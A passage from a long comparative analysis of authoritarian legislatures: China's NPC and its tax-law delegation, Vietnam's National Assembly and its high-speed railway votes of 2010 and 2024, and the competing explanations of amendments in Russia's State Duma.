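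This history suggests another reason why tax bills had so few reversions. Five of the tax laws passed between 2018 and 2023 drew on existing legal rules, according to NPC Observer. If a bill mostly repeats rules that companies and tax offices have followed for decades, the executive has little to change before submitting it and the legislature has little to change back. The State Council had secured the rules it wanted long before there was a bill. An approval rate doesn't measure this earlier influence, just as it didn't measure the decree-laws of Brazil's generals.

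On 12 March 2026 the NPC ended the 1985 delegation in a single decision that declared 35 old instruments lapsed. Thirty-three of them, such as voting rules for past sessions, had already served their purpose. Only the delegation and a 1988 law on state-owned industrial enterprises still had any effect. The NPC Standing Committee's *关于法律清理工作情况和有关法律和决定处理意见的报告* (2026) explained that both had once played an important part in China's development but no longer suited the needs of further reform.

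There is no sign that the legislature took this power back against the government's wishes. During the review, the NPCSC had asked the State Council's general office and other state bodies for suggestions. Decisions already made under the delegation remain valid, so no existing tax disappeared. By the end of 2024, 14 of China's 18 taxes already had their own laws.

The remaining four taxes still matter. The consumption tax, for example, raises more than a trillion yuan (about $145 billion) a year. Caixin Global's *China steps up tax law reforms to strengthen local finances* (2026) reports that the government planned to submit a consumption tax law in 2025 but did not, and hoped to make progress in 2026. The provisional rules remain in force for now, and the NPCSC's report does not make clear how far the State Council can still amend them.

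The government also has a newer way to depart from existing laws. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains that since late 2012 the NPCSC has allowed reform trials that would otherwise break the law, but only for a fixed period. The NPCSC's review listed 26 expired decisions on such trials, many limited to particular cities or provinces. Because the permission expires, the government has to ask again, which the 1985 delegation never required. But this may not make the government change its plans, since a routine renewal could be as much of a formality as a unanimous vote.

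### Whether the party has already decided

Even if every reversal took place, the legislature might not constrain anyone important. The party leadership might settle the big questions first and leave ministries to fight over the rest. Ben Noble has found similar fights between ministries in Russia's legislature.

Sceptics can point out that party leaders approve the general direction of important bills before the legislature sees them, and that legislators are not known to have overturned a clear leadership decision on any of these bills. The leadership also got the security law it wanted for Hong Kong in less than two weeks. Williamson and Magaloni conclude, however, that legislators can shape major policies through coalitions and dealings with officials, even where the broader outcome is rarely in doubt.

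The finding that party attention increases amendments also supports the sceptical view, since independent legislators might be expected to amend bills most when the party was paying less attention. Some amendments may therefore be a way for the leadership to correct ministries that have written their own interests into a draft.

The government as a whole can also lose, not only individual ministries. The State Council had approved the exemption in the Anti-Monopoly Law at a meeting of the country's most senior government officials. When the exemption was removed, the government got a different law from the one it had submitted. This constrained the government, even if it did not constrain the party leader.

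Party leaders probably do not settle everything they care about, either. According to Tanner, they left so much detail open because they disagreed with one another and lacked time and expertise. A question they left open because they could not agree on it may be very important. Whether competition law applies to banks and railways, for instance, affects a large part of the economy.

A stronger sceptical argument is that China does not need a legislature for any of this. The defeated ministries mainly needed to see the final draft and get a second hearing, and the State Council could in principle provide both by publishing the draft and allowing appeals. In practice, it had published an earlier draft of only about half of its bills, and a ministry that lost there had few other places to appeal. The NPCSC's readings gave such ministries another chance to object after the government had committed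 itself to a text.

To refute the sceptic outright, researchers would need to find a bill from which the legislature removed a clause that the party's top leader had personally backed. Such a bill would be hard to recognise because, although outsiders can now read many drafts of Chinese laws, they rarely see the short reports on which the party leadership bases its decisions.

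## Vietnam's National Assembly: one famous refusal and a sceptical reading

Vietnam's National Assembly is more open than China's NPC. Voters elect its deputies directly, with more candidates than seats, and deputies question ministers on live television. But the Communist Party vets every candidate, and in 2010 more than 90% of the nearly 500 deputies were party members.

In June 2010, the Assembly refused to approve a $56 billion high-speed railway that the prime minister wanted. According to VUSTA's *More information on the North-South High Speed Railway* (2020), Nghiem Vu Khai, who had read the draft resolution to the deputies, said ten years later that it was the only one the Assembly had failed to pass since 1946. Scholars disagree about whether the refusal showed independence or whether party leaders let deputies embarrass the government.

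### The railway vote of June 2010

The line would have run 1,570 kilometres from Hanoi to Ho Chi Minh City, using Japanese technology and trains travelling at 300 kilometres an hour. Its estimated cost was between half and two-thirds of Vietnam's annual economic output. The government needed the Assembly's approval to start because Vietnamese law required it for any project costing more than $1.9 billion, according to the newspaper report *越南国会否决560亿美元高铁项目* (2010).

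Deputies debated the railway on 8 June. According to VietNamNet Bridge's *NA deputies debate North-South express railway* (2010), the project's supporters included deputies from provinces along the route and others whom the state railway company had invited to see fast trains abroad. One supporter compared the beaches of central Vietnam to sleeping fairies that the railway would wake. Sung Thi Chu, a deputy from Yen Bai, replied that only 11 countries had such railways and that none was longer than 500 kilometres. Others asked why Vietnam needed a bullet train when some of its people still crossed rivers by hanging from cables. Tran Thi Quoc Khanh feared that foreign loans would leave Vietnam in the same trouble as Greece, even though she represented Hanoi, where the line would begin.

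On 19 June the deputies voted on a resolution with two options, and neither won a majority, according to Báo Bình Dương's *National Assembly rejects express railway project* (2010). The Assembly kept foreign reporters out and did not publish how each deputy voted, and the reported totals differ. Nguyen (2024), in *The Political Economy of Vietnam's North-South High-Speed Rail Project*, gives 37% in favour and 41% against. A pseudonymous columnist, The Hanoist (2010), in *Vietnam's gravy train derailed*, reports 178 votes against the railway and 157 for it. In *Vietnam legislature rejects bullet train in rare move*, a deputy puts the margin at 20 to 30 votes.

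These three accounts agree fairly well on the margin, since 4% of the 493 deputies is about 20 people. The newspaper report that gives the $1.9 billion rule puts the votes in favour at 209, which does not fit, but that may be the number who voted against, because it equals 42% of the Assembly. On any of these counts, the railway fell well short of the 247 votes needed for a majority of all deputies. Opponents outnumbered supporters, unlike in China's fuel-tax defeat of 1999, when only six members voted no.

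### Whether the party had already approved the railway

The vote would matter far more if the party's top leaders had already endorsed the project, and Nguyen writes that both the Politburo and the larger Central Committee had. If so, the deputies rejected something the country's most powerful people wanted, which no one has shown China's legislators doing.

Two accounts from 2010 disagree with Nguyen. Le Dang Doanh, a former government economic adviser, described the railway as a very rare case that the Politburo had not endorsed. Viet Tan's *Vietnam legislature evolving, but still communist* (2010) quotes him as saying, "That’s why the National Assembly were free to vote." He added that deputies who belong to the party must accept a Politburo resolution. The Hanoist, citing an unnamed source, reported that the Politburo's members could not agree and passed the question to the Assembly.

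The 2010 accounts are more convincing about the situation on the day of the vote. Nguyen's source for the party's approval is a news article from July 2009, almost a year before the vote. The leaders may have supported the idea then and later failed to agree on the proposal itself. Neither Doanh nor The Hanoist produced a document, but their version more easily explains how so many party members could vote no.

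The Hanoist describes several groups that opposed the railway for different reasons. Deputies close to the military reportedly feared that it would take money from modernising the armed forces. Academics in the Assembly worried about the budget deficit and state debt, which had risen to around half of annual output. Other critics expected bribery over Japanese contracts, because four consultants from Tokyo had recently admitted bribing officials in Ho Chi Minh City over a highway. Prime Minister Nguyen Tan Dung had also angered people with earlier projects, including a bauxite mine that a Chinese state company would help to build.

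The timing mattered too, because the party would choose its leaders in January 2011. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2015) explain in *Vietnam* that rivals often try to damage one another before a party congress by exposing corruption or taking credit for popular policies. The railway's defeat was therefore useful to Dung's opponents, but he remained prime minister until 2016.

The vote constrained the government, which had wanted to build the railway and could not. Whether it constrained the party leadership is much less clear. If the Politburo was divided, the deputies had no decision to overturn. Without an Assembly, the leaders would have had to settle the argument themselves, and they might have shelved the railway anyway.

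### How the railway came back

The Assembly's leaders presented the result as a request for more work, not a rejection. Nguyen Phu Trong, then its chairman and later the party's general secretary, said deputies had asked the government to keep studying the country's transport system.

In November 2010 the transport minister, Ho Nghia Dung, told deputies that the Assembly had not forbidden a feasibility study of the railway, according to DTiNews' *Transport Minister*. Nguyen Minh Thuyet, one of the railway's leading critics, replied that the government had every right to study it but should not claim the Assembly's permission. The minister promised that building would begin only if the Assembly approved. Japan's aid agency, JICA, then studied two sections of the line at Vietnam's request and reported in June 2013 in *Nghiên cứu lập dự án cho các dự án đường sắt*.

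The next serious dispute was between ministries. In early 2019 the transport ministry proposed a $58.7 billion line for trains at 320 kilometres an hour, and the planning ministry responded with a $26 billion line for trains at 200. As in China, much of the argument over what to build happened before deputies had anything to vote on.

This time the party committed itself to the railway before the Assembly voted. Báo Bình Dương reports that the Politburo met on 18 September 2024 and called the project highly important and necessary. The Central Committee voted for it the same month. On 30 November the Assembly approved it, with 443 of the 454 deputies present in favour, 7 against and 4 not voting, according to Báo Hải Dương's *National Assembly finalizes investment in North-South high-speed railway* (2024). VOV's *US$67.3 billion high speed railway project sails through National Assembly*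 (2024) puts support at 92.48%, evidently as a share of all deputies, including those absent.

| | June 2010 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | $56 billion | $67 billion |
| Cost as a share of annual output | Half to two-thirds | About 16% |
| Design speed | 300 km/h | 350 km/h |
| Position of party leaders | Disputed, probably undecided | In favour |
| Deputies in favour | About 37% | 92% |
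| Deputies against | About 41% | 1.5% |

Deputies still had doubts in 2024. One recalled that an urban railway in Hanoi had missed 12 deadlines and another had missed 14 (Phạm and Cao, *Submitting to the National Assembly the North-South high-speed railway project*). These doubts led to hardly any votes against the project. One likely reason is that the party had endorsed it. Another is that the economy had grown so much that the railway no longer threatened to bankrupt the country. Both factors changed between the two votes, so we cannot determine how much each one mattered by comparing the votes.

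The first refusal could also have influenced the second proposal. In 2010 a Hanoi consultant, Nguyen Tran Bat, predicted that ministers would have to prepare projects more carefully before submitting them. According to Báo Hải Dương, the study behind the 2024 proposal discussed why the Assembly had refused the first one, including concerns about the line's speed, operation and funding.

But the government conceded little on the design. The new line would be faster than the one in the old plan, and Nguyen reports that it would have room for 364,000 passengers a day, although forecast demand for 2050 is only 40% of that. Economic growth did more than any changes to the plan to address the deputies' complaint about cost.

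The government planned a feasibility study for 2025 and 2026, with construction to start in late 2027 and finish by 2035, according to Báo Nghệ An. In April 2026 Tô Lâm, Vietnam's leader, rode high-speed trains on a state visit to China and praised them repeatedly. The Vietnamese's *Tô Lâm Eyes China's High-Speed Rail Success to Accelerate Việt Nam's Megaprojects* (2026) reports that many people took this as a signal to speed up Vietnam's own lines.

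### Which delegates question ministers

Individual votes are secret, so researchers have studied what deputies say. Twice a year, deputies question the prime minister and other ministers in televised query sessions. In one survey, 60% of Vietnamese citizens said they watched some of these broadcasts, and another 24% said they watched them in full.

Malesky and Schuler (2010), in *Nodding or Needling*, analysed the transcripts of four query sessions of the Assembly elected in 2007. They recorded whether each of the 776 questions criticised the minister, raised a local issue or mentioned the deputy's constituents. Only 162 of the 493 deputies asked a question. Malesky and Schuler then compared the questions with the deputies' biographies to see what kind of deputy spoke up.

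Deputies nominated by central party or state bodies, who depended on those bodies for promotion, were less willing to take part, challenge the government or speak for voters than deputies nominated in the provinces. Deputies who had won close elections asked more critical questions than those with safe seats. The clearest difference was among full-time local deputies, who were three times as likely as their peers to question and criticise ministers and twice as likely to raise local matters.

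Malesky and Schuler see this as evidence of co-optation. The party lets some deputies speak for people outside the ruling elite, but uses the rules for nominations, elections and jobs to control how many do so and how far they go. If the party wanted a quieter Assembly, it could nominate more deputies centrally without forbidding anyone to speak.

The results do not show that a close election makes a deputy bolder. Party officials give favoured candidates easier districts, so a deputy with a safe seat may be someone the party already trusted. Full-time deputies might likewise have been more outspoken to begin with. The study also measures questions but not their effects, and a minister who is criticised for an hour on television may still change nothing.

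### An experiment with publicity

In democracies, publishing what legislators do can make them work harder, because voters may punish the lazy ones. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, tested whether it has the same effect in Vietnam. Working with VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper, they randomly chose 144 of 463 deputies and gave each a web page with debates, transcripts of the deputy's questions and a scorecard, which the team updated during the Assembly's sixth session. The other deputies got no page.

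On average, the pages had no detectable effect on what deputies did. The team then looked at whether the effect depended on how many people in a deputy's province had internet subscriptions. In simple form, this kind of analysis assumes that

$$\text{effect of a web page} = a + b \times \text{internet subscription rate}$$

where $a$ is the effect in a province with no subscribers and $b$ is how much the effect changes as the rate rises. The estimate of $b$ was negative for critical questions. Where about 8% of people had subscriptions, as in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, deputies with a page asked significantly fewer questions. Their direct criticism of ministers was also more than 12% below that of deputies without one.

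Deputies with pages were also 10% less likely to win re-election in 2011. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters had reacted to the pages. Instead, officials were less likely to nominate these deputies again, or gave them districts that were harder to win. Deputies whose criticism was easy for the public to find therefore had good reason to keep quiet.

The World Bank comment *Sunshine works* (2013) disputes this interpretation. It points to significant differences between the two groups of deputies before the experiment began. It also notes that for the more than 80% of deputies who worked in provinces with less internet use, the team's own results predict a small positive effect that might be due to chance. Deputies in places with more internet use were generally more critical of ministers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that public access to information silenced them.

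Another difficulty with the internet result is that the team randomly chose which deputies got a web page, but not which ones lived in a province with good internet access. Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City differ from rural provinces in wealth, politics and the careers open to their deputies, and any of these might explain why publicity worked differently there. The findings on re-election are harder to dismiss because they directly compare deputies with and without pages, though the earlier differences between the groups could still have affected the results.

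A later experiment, reported in *Testing legislator responsiveness to citizens and firms in single-party regimes* (Todd, Malesky and colleagues, 2021), gave deputies information rather than publicity. Before debates in 2018, the researchers told randomly chosen deputies what citizens thought. These deputies prepared more and were more likely to speak than others, but the evidence that they changed what they said was mixed. Some deputies will evidently respond to the public if told what it wants, but their need to be told raises doubts about how much the party can learn from them.

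### Schuler's case that the Assembly mainly signals strength

Paul Schuler worked on several of these studies but became sceptical that Vietnam's Assembly constrains or informs the party. He argues in *United Front* that the Assembly's main job is to display the party's dominance and legitimacy through high turnout and nearly unanimous support, even for controversial laws.

Schuler's argument is that because a legislature works in public, leaders can use it to display unity, but unpleasant news and checks on the leader spoil that display. Leaders can gather information more safely in private and bargain with rivals inside the party. When they have to choose, they keep the display and give up the legislature's other benefits. Schuler thinks this is why communist leaders sometimes complain that their legislatures are too docile but never make the changes that would free them.

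Schuler therefore has to explain why Vietnam's party made its Assembly livelier. He argues that party leaders give a good deal of independent power to the government, led by the prime minister. When something goes wrong, they can encourage deputies to criticise the government and so direct blame away from the party. On this account, open criticism is part of a struggle within the elite. Vu, in *Book Review*, quotes Schuler's comparison of the Assembly's debates to a tap that the regime can turn up or down.

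Schuler's leading example is the Vinashin affair. Vinashin, a large state-owned company, had run up more than $4 billion in debt. State media published leaked stories about the debt, and in early November 2010 Thuyet, the deputy who had opposed the railway, called on live television for a vote of confidence in the prime minister. No one punished him, whereas regimes in Eritrea and Syria jailed or killed legislators who had challenged their leaders. Schuler concludes that powerful people in the party must have found Thuyet's speech useful.

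Thuyet's escape alone cannot prove this, since a confident regime might also tolerate a critic whom nobody had encouraged. For broader evidence, Schuler used automated text analysis and public opinion data to compare citizens' concerns with deputies' debates. Deputies took up controversial issues only when the government, rather than the party, was responsible for them. If they were mainly passing on public anger, they should have raised the party's issues too.

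He also found that party leaders, rather than the economic reformers in the government, had supported giving the Assembly more staff, televised query sessions and regular confidence votes. This fits his argument well, because the government would have had little reason to strengthen its own critics.

Finally, Schuler tested whether the display works in an online survey experiment. Vietnamese citizens who received information about the Assembly's activities came to see it as more competitive and meaningful, which raised their support for the party. This shows that a lively Assembly benefits the party, but not that display is its main purpose, because an Assembly that actually restrained officials might impress citizens just as much.

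### Testing Schuler's argument on the railway

Much of the railway story fits Schuler's argument. The deputies attacked a government project, the prime minister had rivals who gained from its defeat, and party leaders had not told their members to support it. David Koh, a Singapore-based researcher quoted by Viet Tan, thought the vote showed that people could influence some questions, but not Vietnam's maritime dispute with China. Schuler later found a similar limit in the debates.

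The vote fits less well with the idea that the Assembly exists to show unity, because party members split almost evenly on the country's largest railway project. If the leaders had only wanted to stop Dung, the Politburo could have rejected the railway in private. But according to The Hanoist, the leaders could not agree. If so, the deputies' votes settled a question the leadership had left open.

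Schuler's theory can be tested because it predicts which subjects delegates will debate. A heated debate over one of the party's own policies, or the defeat of a project the Politburo had formally endorsed, would count against it. Without that prediction, the theory would fit any result, since it treats unanimous votes as displays of strength and divided votes as attacks that party leaders allowed.

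If party leaders had approved the railway and still stood by it in June 2010, the vote is the strongest available evidence against Schuler. The minutes of the Politburo's discussions in spring 2010 would probably show whether they did, but they are not public.

Schuler cites research on Vietnam's local legislatures which found that governance improved when the authorities abolished them. The result may not apply to the national Assembly, which has much more power and public attention than local councils. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a legislature does some good just because a regime pays for one.

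### Confidence votes and the Assembly under Tô Lâm

Since 2013, deputies have also graded senior officials in regular confidence votes. The ballot offers "high confidence", "confidence" and "low confidence", but not "no confidence". In the first round, about a third of the deputies gave Dung the lowest grade, but he kept his job. The grades are therefore closer to the dissent votes on Chinese court reports than to a power of dismissal. Officials and their rivals can see from the grades how much support each minister has, so a poor result can hurt an ambitious politician even if nobody has to resign.

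These votes could make ministers more careful, as Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions would predict. But party leaders pushed for the votes, and a bad grade for a minister gives them another reason to discipline the government. A minister who changes a policy to earn a better grade may be responding to the deputies or to the party leaders.

Vietnam has had room for such contests because it usually divided power at the top. Malesky (2020), in *Enhancing the Literature on Authoritarian Regimes*, notes that until 2018 different people served as party leader, president and prime minister, each with separate responsibilities and followers. In China one man leads both the party and the state. In *A Balance of Power*, an APARC interview from January 2021, Schuler predicted that if the party merged its posts with the state's or supervised the government more directly, it would have less use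 for the Assembly. Deputies would then concentrate on technical details and challenge ministers less.

Tô Lâm became general secretary in August 2024, and by April 2026 he was also president. *Vietnam in 2025* (Malesky 2026) describes an unusual concentration of authority that allowed the leadership to merge provinces, reorganise the state and push ahead with large projects, while tightening party discipline and control of information. In June 2025 the Assembly unanimously amended the constitution to abolish the district level of local government, and many officials lost their posts as a result.

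Schuler's prediction would lead us to expect the unanimous vote and the 443 votes for the railway. We would also expect them if deputies had become more afraid, since the anti-corruption campaign continued throughout this period. Near-unanimity was normal in Vietnam long before Tô Lâm, so we can learn little from a few lopsided votes about how the Assembly has changed. The query sessions would be a better guide. Researchers could repeat Malesky and Schuler's count of critical questions and see whether provincial, full-time deputies still ask more of them than deputies whose careers depend on Hanoi.

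## Russia's State Duma: ministries fighting through amendments

The State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, has online databases of bills, proposed amendments and votes, so researchers can follow a bill more closely there than in Vietnam. They have found that the government's bills often change a great deal in the Duma, even though the ruling party, United Russia, has held a majority since 2003. Of two scholars who studied these changes, Ben Noble thinks most come from rival ministries, while Gerrit Krol thinks loyal deputies win them as a reward.

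### Three readings and a safe majority

Deputies vote on the general idea of an ordinary bill at its first reading. Deputies, senators, the government and others can then propose amendments. The committee in charge of the bill lists these, and deputies vote on them at the second reading. The third reading is a vote on the finished text, which then goes to the upper house and the president. Anyone who wants to change the wording therefore has to act before the second reading.

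United Russia had 315 of the 450 seats from 2007 to 2011, enough to pass constitutional changes in the Duma without votes from any other party. The Moscow Times' *Duma Ends in Rubber Stamp Ruling Frenzy* (2011) called that Duma the "Approval Ministry". According to Window on Eurasia (2021), a blog that summarises Russian reporting, 99.9% of United Russia's deputies had supported the bills that reached a final vote since 2004. Many Communists and members of the nationalist LDPR showed disagreement by staying away from the vote. The Duma that sat from 2016 to 2021 discussed each measure for an average of 18 minutes.

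### How 837 bills changed

Many authoritarian parliaments change budget bills. Noble (2020), in *Authoritarian Amendments*, argues that amendments can come from disputes inside the executive. He collected bills that Russia's president or government submitted and that became law between 2008 and 2013. After removing some types of bill to make the rest comparable, he compared each of the remaining 837 with the final law.

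His doctoral thesis, *Rethinking 'Rubber Stamps'* (2015), measures change using the "unique word frequency difference". The basic idea is to compare how often each word appears in the bill and in the law. If a law requires factory inspections "twice" a year where the bill required them "once", the counts differ for two words. Moving an article to another page doesn't change any counts, which is useful because it rarely affects what a law does. But like the measures used for Chinese bills, the measure doesn't capture how important a change is.

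Most of the bills changed, some of them dramatically. The thesis also covers bills from 2003 to 2013, some of which grew in length by more than 500%. In his summary for The Conversation, Noble gives the example of a two-page bill on the state registration of aircraft, which entered the Duma in June 2013. When deputies adopted it that October, it had 65 pages and covered complex details of tax law.

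That example shows how much a bill can grow, but it is poor evidence that anyone resisted the original proposal, because the added tax rules had nothing to do with aircraft. Someone probably added them because the bill was already moving through the Duma.

A later case shows why amending an existing bill can be attractive. In July 2020, according to Noble's *Russian Parliamentary Jostling in a Time of Pandemic* (2020), the Duma allowed voting over several days by amending a 2012 bill about party members of electoral commissions, although its rules forbid amendments outside the scope of the bill that passed first reading. Noble thinks this was meant to make the change quickly and with less scrutiny. A heavily amended bill may therefore have received less attention from deputies than one that passed unchanged.

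To find out who caused the changes, Noble tested which features of a bill went with larger changes and traced individual bills in detail. Both methods led him to conclude that the changes generally came from disagreements among ministers and other members of the executive, not from deputies' own ideas, and that deputies approved whatever the executive settled on. The case studies are stronger evidence for this, because a statistical pattern cannot show who asked for a particular clause.

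The 837 bills also exclude every executive bill that failed. Noble examined 39 failures in his thesis, where he argues that members of the executive may have their own reasons to kill a bill they submitted.

### How an excluded minister can reply

In principle, ministers settle their disagreements before the government sends a bill to the Duma. The ministry drafting a bill normally needs the consent of other ministries, which can take a very long time to get. A government in a hurry may submit a bill while ministers are still arguing about details. It may also leave some ministers out of the discussion, and they then learn what the bill contains only when it reaches the Duma.

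A ministry can also avoid asking other ministries for consent by giving its draft to a friendly deputy. The bill then enters the Duma as the deputy's proposal, and the other ministries see it at the same time as everyone else. In 2019, for example, a deputy and a senator introduced a bill that the Ministry of Finance had written.

An excluded minister can still respond before the bill's second reading, which serves as a fairly clear deadline. The minister can identify objectionable provisions in the published bill, raise them with the ministry behind it, negotiate new wording, and have the government or a deputy propose that wording as an amendment. If the ministries agree, deputies vote for the amendment.

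Noble argues that obedient deputies make it easier for ministries to fight over bills through amendments. If deputies had strong views of their own, ministers would risk losing control of a bill by reopening it. Because United Russia will approve almost any settlement, ministers can keep negotiating after the cabinet has formally decided. On this account, a very loyal legislature could pass many amendments, whereas we would expect it to pass few if amendments came from independent deputies.

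Public debate in the Duma can be misleading. In November 2019 a Russian newspaper reported "unexpected criticism" from deputies of a government bill to make Promsvyazbank the main bank for the defence industry. The criticism reflected a dispute outside the Duma. Noble explains in *Volodin's Duma* that the Ministry of Finance had drafted the bill on President Vladimir Putin's orders, and that the Ministry of Defence and Rostec, a state corporation, opposed it.

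Putin had publicly supported the bank bill, but Noble doubts that the case shows defiance, because Putin has taken positions on so many subjects that he can't care equally about all of them. The Duma is much less troublesome when the president clearly wants something. Putin's bill on organised crime passed its first reading on 21 February 2019 and its third on 14 March, without any votes against it.

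If a ministry changes a rival's bill in the Duma, the Duma's procedure may have constrained the rival even if the deputies had no view of their own. The cabinet might have changed the bill elsewhere anyway, so the Duma makes the most difference when a minister would otherwise have learned of a decision too late. China's Ministry of Commerce used the legislative stage similarly when it fought exemptions to the Anti-Monopoly Law.

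### Krol's case for the deputies

Krol (2015), in *Legislators and Parties in Authoritarian Systems*, attributes more influence to deputies. He argues that a ruling party must reward its members for loyalty, and that one reward is support for their policy proposals. Unlike a car or a salary, this form of co-optation can change a law.

Krol studied 4,364 amendments to government bills in three successive Dumas, starting with the one elected in 2003. He chose bills that the Duma's bulletin described as priorities. If a bill had far more than 100 proposed amendments, he sampled 100 at random and weighted them to account for the rest. The table shows what share of each sponsor's amendments passed.

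| Sponsor | Duma elected in 2003 | Duma elected in 2007 | Duma elected in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Russia deputies | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Communist deputies | 42% | 42% | 55% |
| LDPR deputies | 94% | 79% | 83% |
| A Just Russia deputies (Rodina in 2003) | 53% | 67% | 34% |
| The government | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The LDPR's success rate is high partly because many of its amendments also had a sponsor from United Russia (81% in the first of these Dumas). Krol therefore used a regression to separate the effects of different sponsors. In the Duma elected in 2011, United Russia's support for an amendment was 76 percentage points higher if one of its own deputies had sponsored it, other things being equal. Cross-party support was generally weak.

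In his published article, Krol concludes that United Russia rewards loyalty and that government bills receive many amendments, which often change them substantially. He finds that influence over bills is mostly limited to United Russia's deputies, so an opposition deputy who wants to change a law has a strong reason to find a co-sponsor among them.

The main weakness of this evidence, as Krol himself notes, is that the Duma's records name an amendment's sponsor but do not show on whose behalf the sponsor acted. A ministry looking for a deputy to carry its amendment would naturally choose someone from United Russia. Ministries' amendments would then pass under deputies' names, and Krol's table would look the same as it does now.

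His own figures give some reason to suspect this. He estimates that in the Duma elected in 2011, United Russia's deputies sponsored 1,670 amendments to the selected government bills, while the government sponsored only 321. If Noble is right that most important changes come from inside the executive, ministries must have used many deputies as proxies. On Krol's view, the figures show instead that deputies were themselves active in amending bills.

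The name of an amendment's sponsor can be a poor guide to whether the amendment constrains the ruler. In March 2020 the deputy Valentina Tereshkova proposed the most famous amendment of recent years, a last-minute change to Putin's constitutional reform that reset his count of presidential terms and allowed him to stay in office until 2036. Formally, a legislator had amended the president's bill, but the change removed a constraint on him.

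### How to tell the two accounts apart

The best evidence of who wanted an amendment would be its drafting documents. If a deputy's text matches an earlier ministry draft, the ministry probably wanted the change. If the deputy wrote the text first and the ministries resisted, Krol's account is more convincing.

Researchers could also compare deputies within United Russia. Krol's thesis compares parties, so it does not show that more loyal members of the same party do better. If rewards for loyalty matter, deputies who rarely miss a vote should get more of their amendments passed than less reliable colleagues. If ministries are behind most amendments, a deputy's voting record should matter less than whether the bill divided the executive. But almost every United Russia amendment passes, leaving few failures to study. Amendments that passed although every ministry opposed them would be the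 decisive cases.

Corporate lobbying complicates both accounts, because a deputy who proposes an amendment for an oil company is neither settling a fight between ministries nor pursuing his own policy. Lobbying is unregulated in Russia, and Russia.Post's *Duma Bingo* reports that experts valued the market at several hundred million dollars in 2010. Ekaterina Schulmann calls the Duma a kind of administrative stock exchange for Russia's political elites, a description that allows for all of these uses.

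### Who moves money in the budget

Noble's *Amending budget bills in the Russian State Duma* compares the government's bills with the final laws for the budgets of 2002 to 2016. Total spending changed in the Duma only once, rising from 1.87 to 1.95 trillion roubles in the 2002 budget. While preparing the next budget, the government began to consult deputies in "zero readings" before submitting the bill.

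The zero readings may explain part of the fall in changes after that. Deputies could now raise objections before there was a bill to amend, and the government could adjust its plans. A budget that passes unchanged might therefore mean that the government had already taken deputies' objections into account, or that the Duma had become weaker. Noble points out that little is known about who attended these consultations or how well they worked.

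The total stayed the same, but money moved between categories every year. On average, in the budgets for 2011 to 2016, it moved away from administration, defence, security and the economy, and towards areas such as housing, education and social policy. White had noticed a similar pattern in the Supreme Soviet's budgets and cautiously suggested that deputies were responding to the public.

This is less likely for Russia, because the government sponsored about 82% of the successful amendments to the budgets for 2008 to 2016. Some were routine updates. In October 2014, for instance, Putin changed the salaries of officials at the Audit Chamber, which checks state spending, after the budget bill had reached the Duma, so the bill had to change too.

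Other amendments may have continued arguments between ministries. For nearly every budget with available records, the cabinet approved the bill while telling ministers to keep revising it. Two ministers revised the 2014 budget, and the full cabinet did not meet again to approve their changes. Planned spending for 2016 grew by about 337 billion roubles between cabinet approval and the bill's arrival in the Duma.

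That increase shows that cabinet approval had not settled the budget, but it happened before the Duma received the bill. Noble's evidence that the same fights continued in the Duma is weaker. He relies partly on public remarks by Dmitry Medvedev, then prime minister, who told the government to present a unified position while deputies considered the 2015 budget. This suggests that ministers did not always agree, but it does not identify any clause they changed.

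A few budget amendments fit Krol's account better. Stanislav Govorukhin, a United Russia deputy and well-known film director, sponsored a successful amendment to the 2013 budget concerning the film studio Lenfilm. Communist deputies won an increase in healthcare spending in 2014. Noble accepts that deputies, technical updates and quarrels within the executive can all change a budget, but does not estimate how much each contributes.

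### The Duma since the invasion of Ukraine

Bills were already moving faster before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Riddle's *Emergency Law Making* covers 318 bills that entered the Duma after 11 March 2020 and became law. Their median time from registration to publication was 114 days, compared with 177 in the 2011–2016 Duma. The true difference may be smaller, because slow bills from 2020 and 2021 might not have become law in time to be counted.

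Since the invasion of Ukraine, according to Russia.Post, some bills have passed so quickly that not all deputies had time to read them. Increasingly, hundreds of deputies have also put their names to the same bill to show loyalty and unity, a type of bill Russians call a "mass grave".

The Duma that sat from October 2021 to July 2026 passed 2,980 laws in 373 sittings, or about eight per sitting. *Сессия закрыта* (2026), an article in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports that 183 of them dealt with the war and support for soldiers and their families. About 70 more helped absorb the four Ukrainian regions that Russia claimed to annex in 2022. Deputies also used new powers in 2024 to approve the prime minister and other ministers in four days.

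According to the Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, 68.5% of the laws had the support of every party group. Almost a third therefore lacked the support of at least one group, which is far more open disagreement than China's NPC shows. But this disagreement didn't put those laws at risk, because United Russia had won 324 seats in 2021 and could pass ordinary laws alone.

Volodin also reported that 26% of the laws had sponsors from several parties, and that the number of such laws had grown three and a half times since 2021. Krol found weak cross-party support, but he studied amendments rather than whole laws. The opposition parties may have gained some influence by cooperating, or they may have become less of an opposition. Russia.Post reports that their own initiatives still rarely become law, which favours the second explanation.

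The Free Russia Foundation's May 2022 report distinguishes votes that test loyalty from other votes. It concludes that no deputy could confront the president or the executive, but that deputies still represented different interests on matters such as domestic violence and the flat income tax. Supporters of the flat tax later lost when the same Duma introduced higher rates for higher incomes.

Conflict within the elite also continues. Pertsev describes in *Volodin Against the Political Bloc* how Volodin held up a bill from Putin's own staff that would have allowed elections without paper ballots. The delay gave the Communists time to campaign against the bill, and Volodin announced an amendment to keep paper ballots. This resembles the conflicts Noble described, except that the speaker was a party to the dispute rather than just presiding over the chamber where it took place. It also shows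 how much can depend on one powerful official. Noble had warned in 2019 that the Duma's influence under Volodin belonged mainly to the speaker.

Nobody seems to have repeated Noble's or Krol's comparison for laws passed since 2022. Noble's explanation probably still applies to subjects such as banking and taxes, because ministries still have conflicting interests and deputies still approve what the ministries agree on. It is less likely to apply to the war laws, because even a powerful minister might not want to be seen objecting to them. Faster passage also leaves an excluded ministry less time to discover a bill and respond.

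Volodin no longer defends the idea of a debating parliament. Nezavisimaya Gazeta (2026) reports that he criticised "parliamentarism" itself in an April article, on the basis of traditional values. In July, Free Russia Foundation (2026) called the coming election largely predetermined, amid a crackdown that had reached even officially registered opposition politicians.

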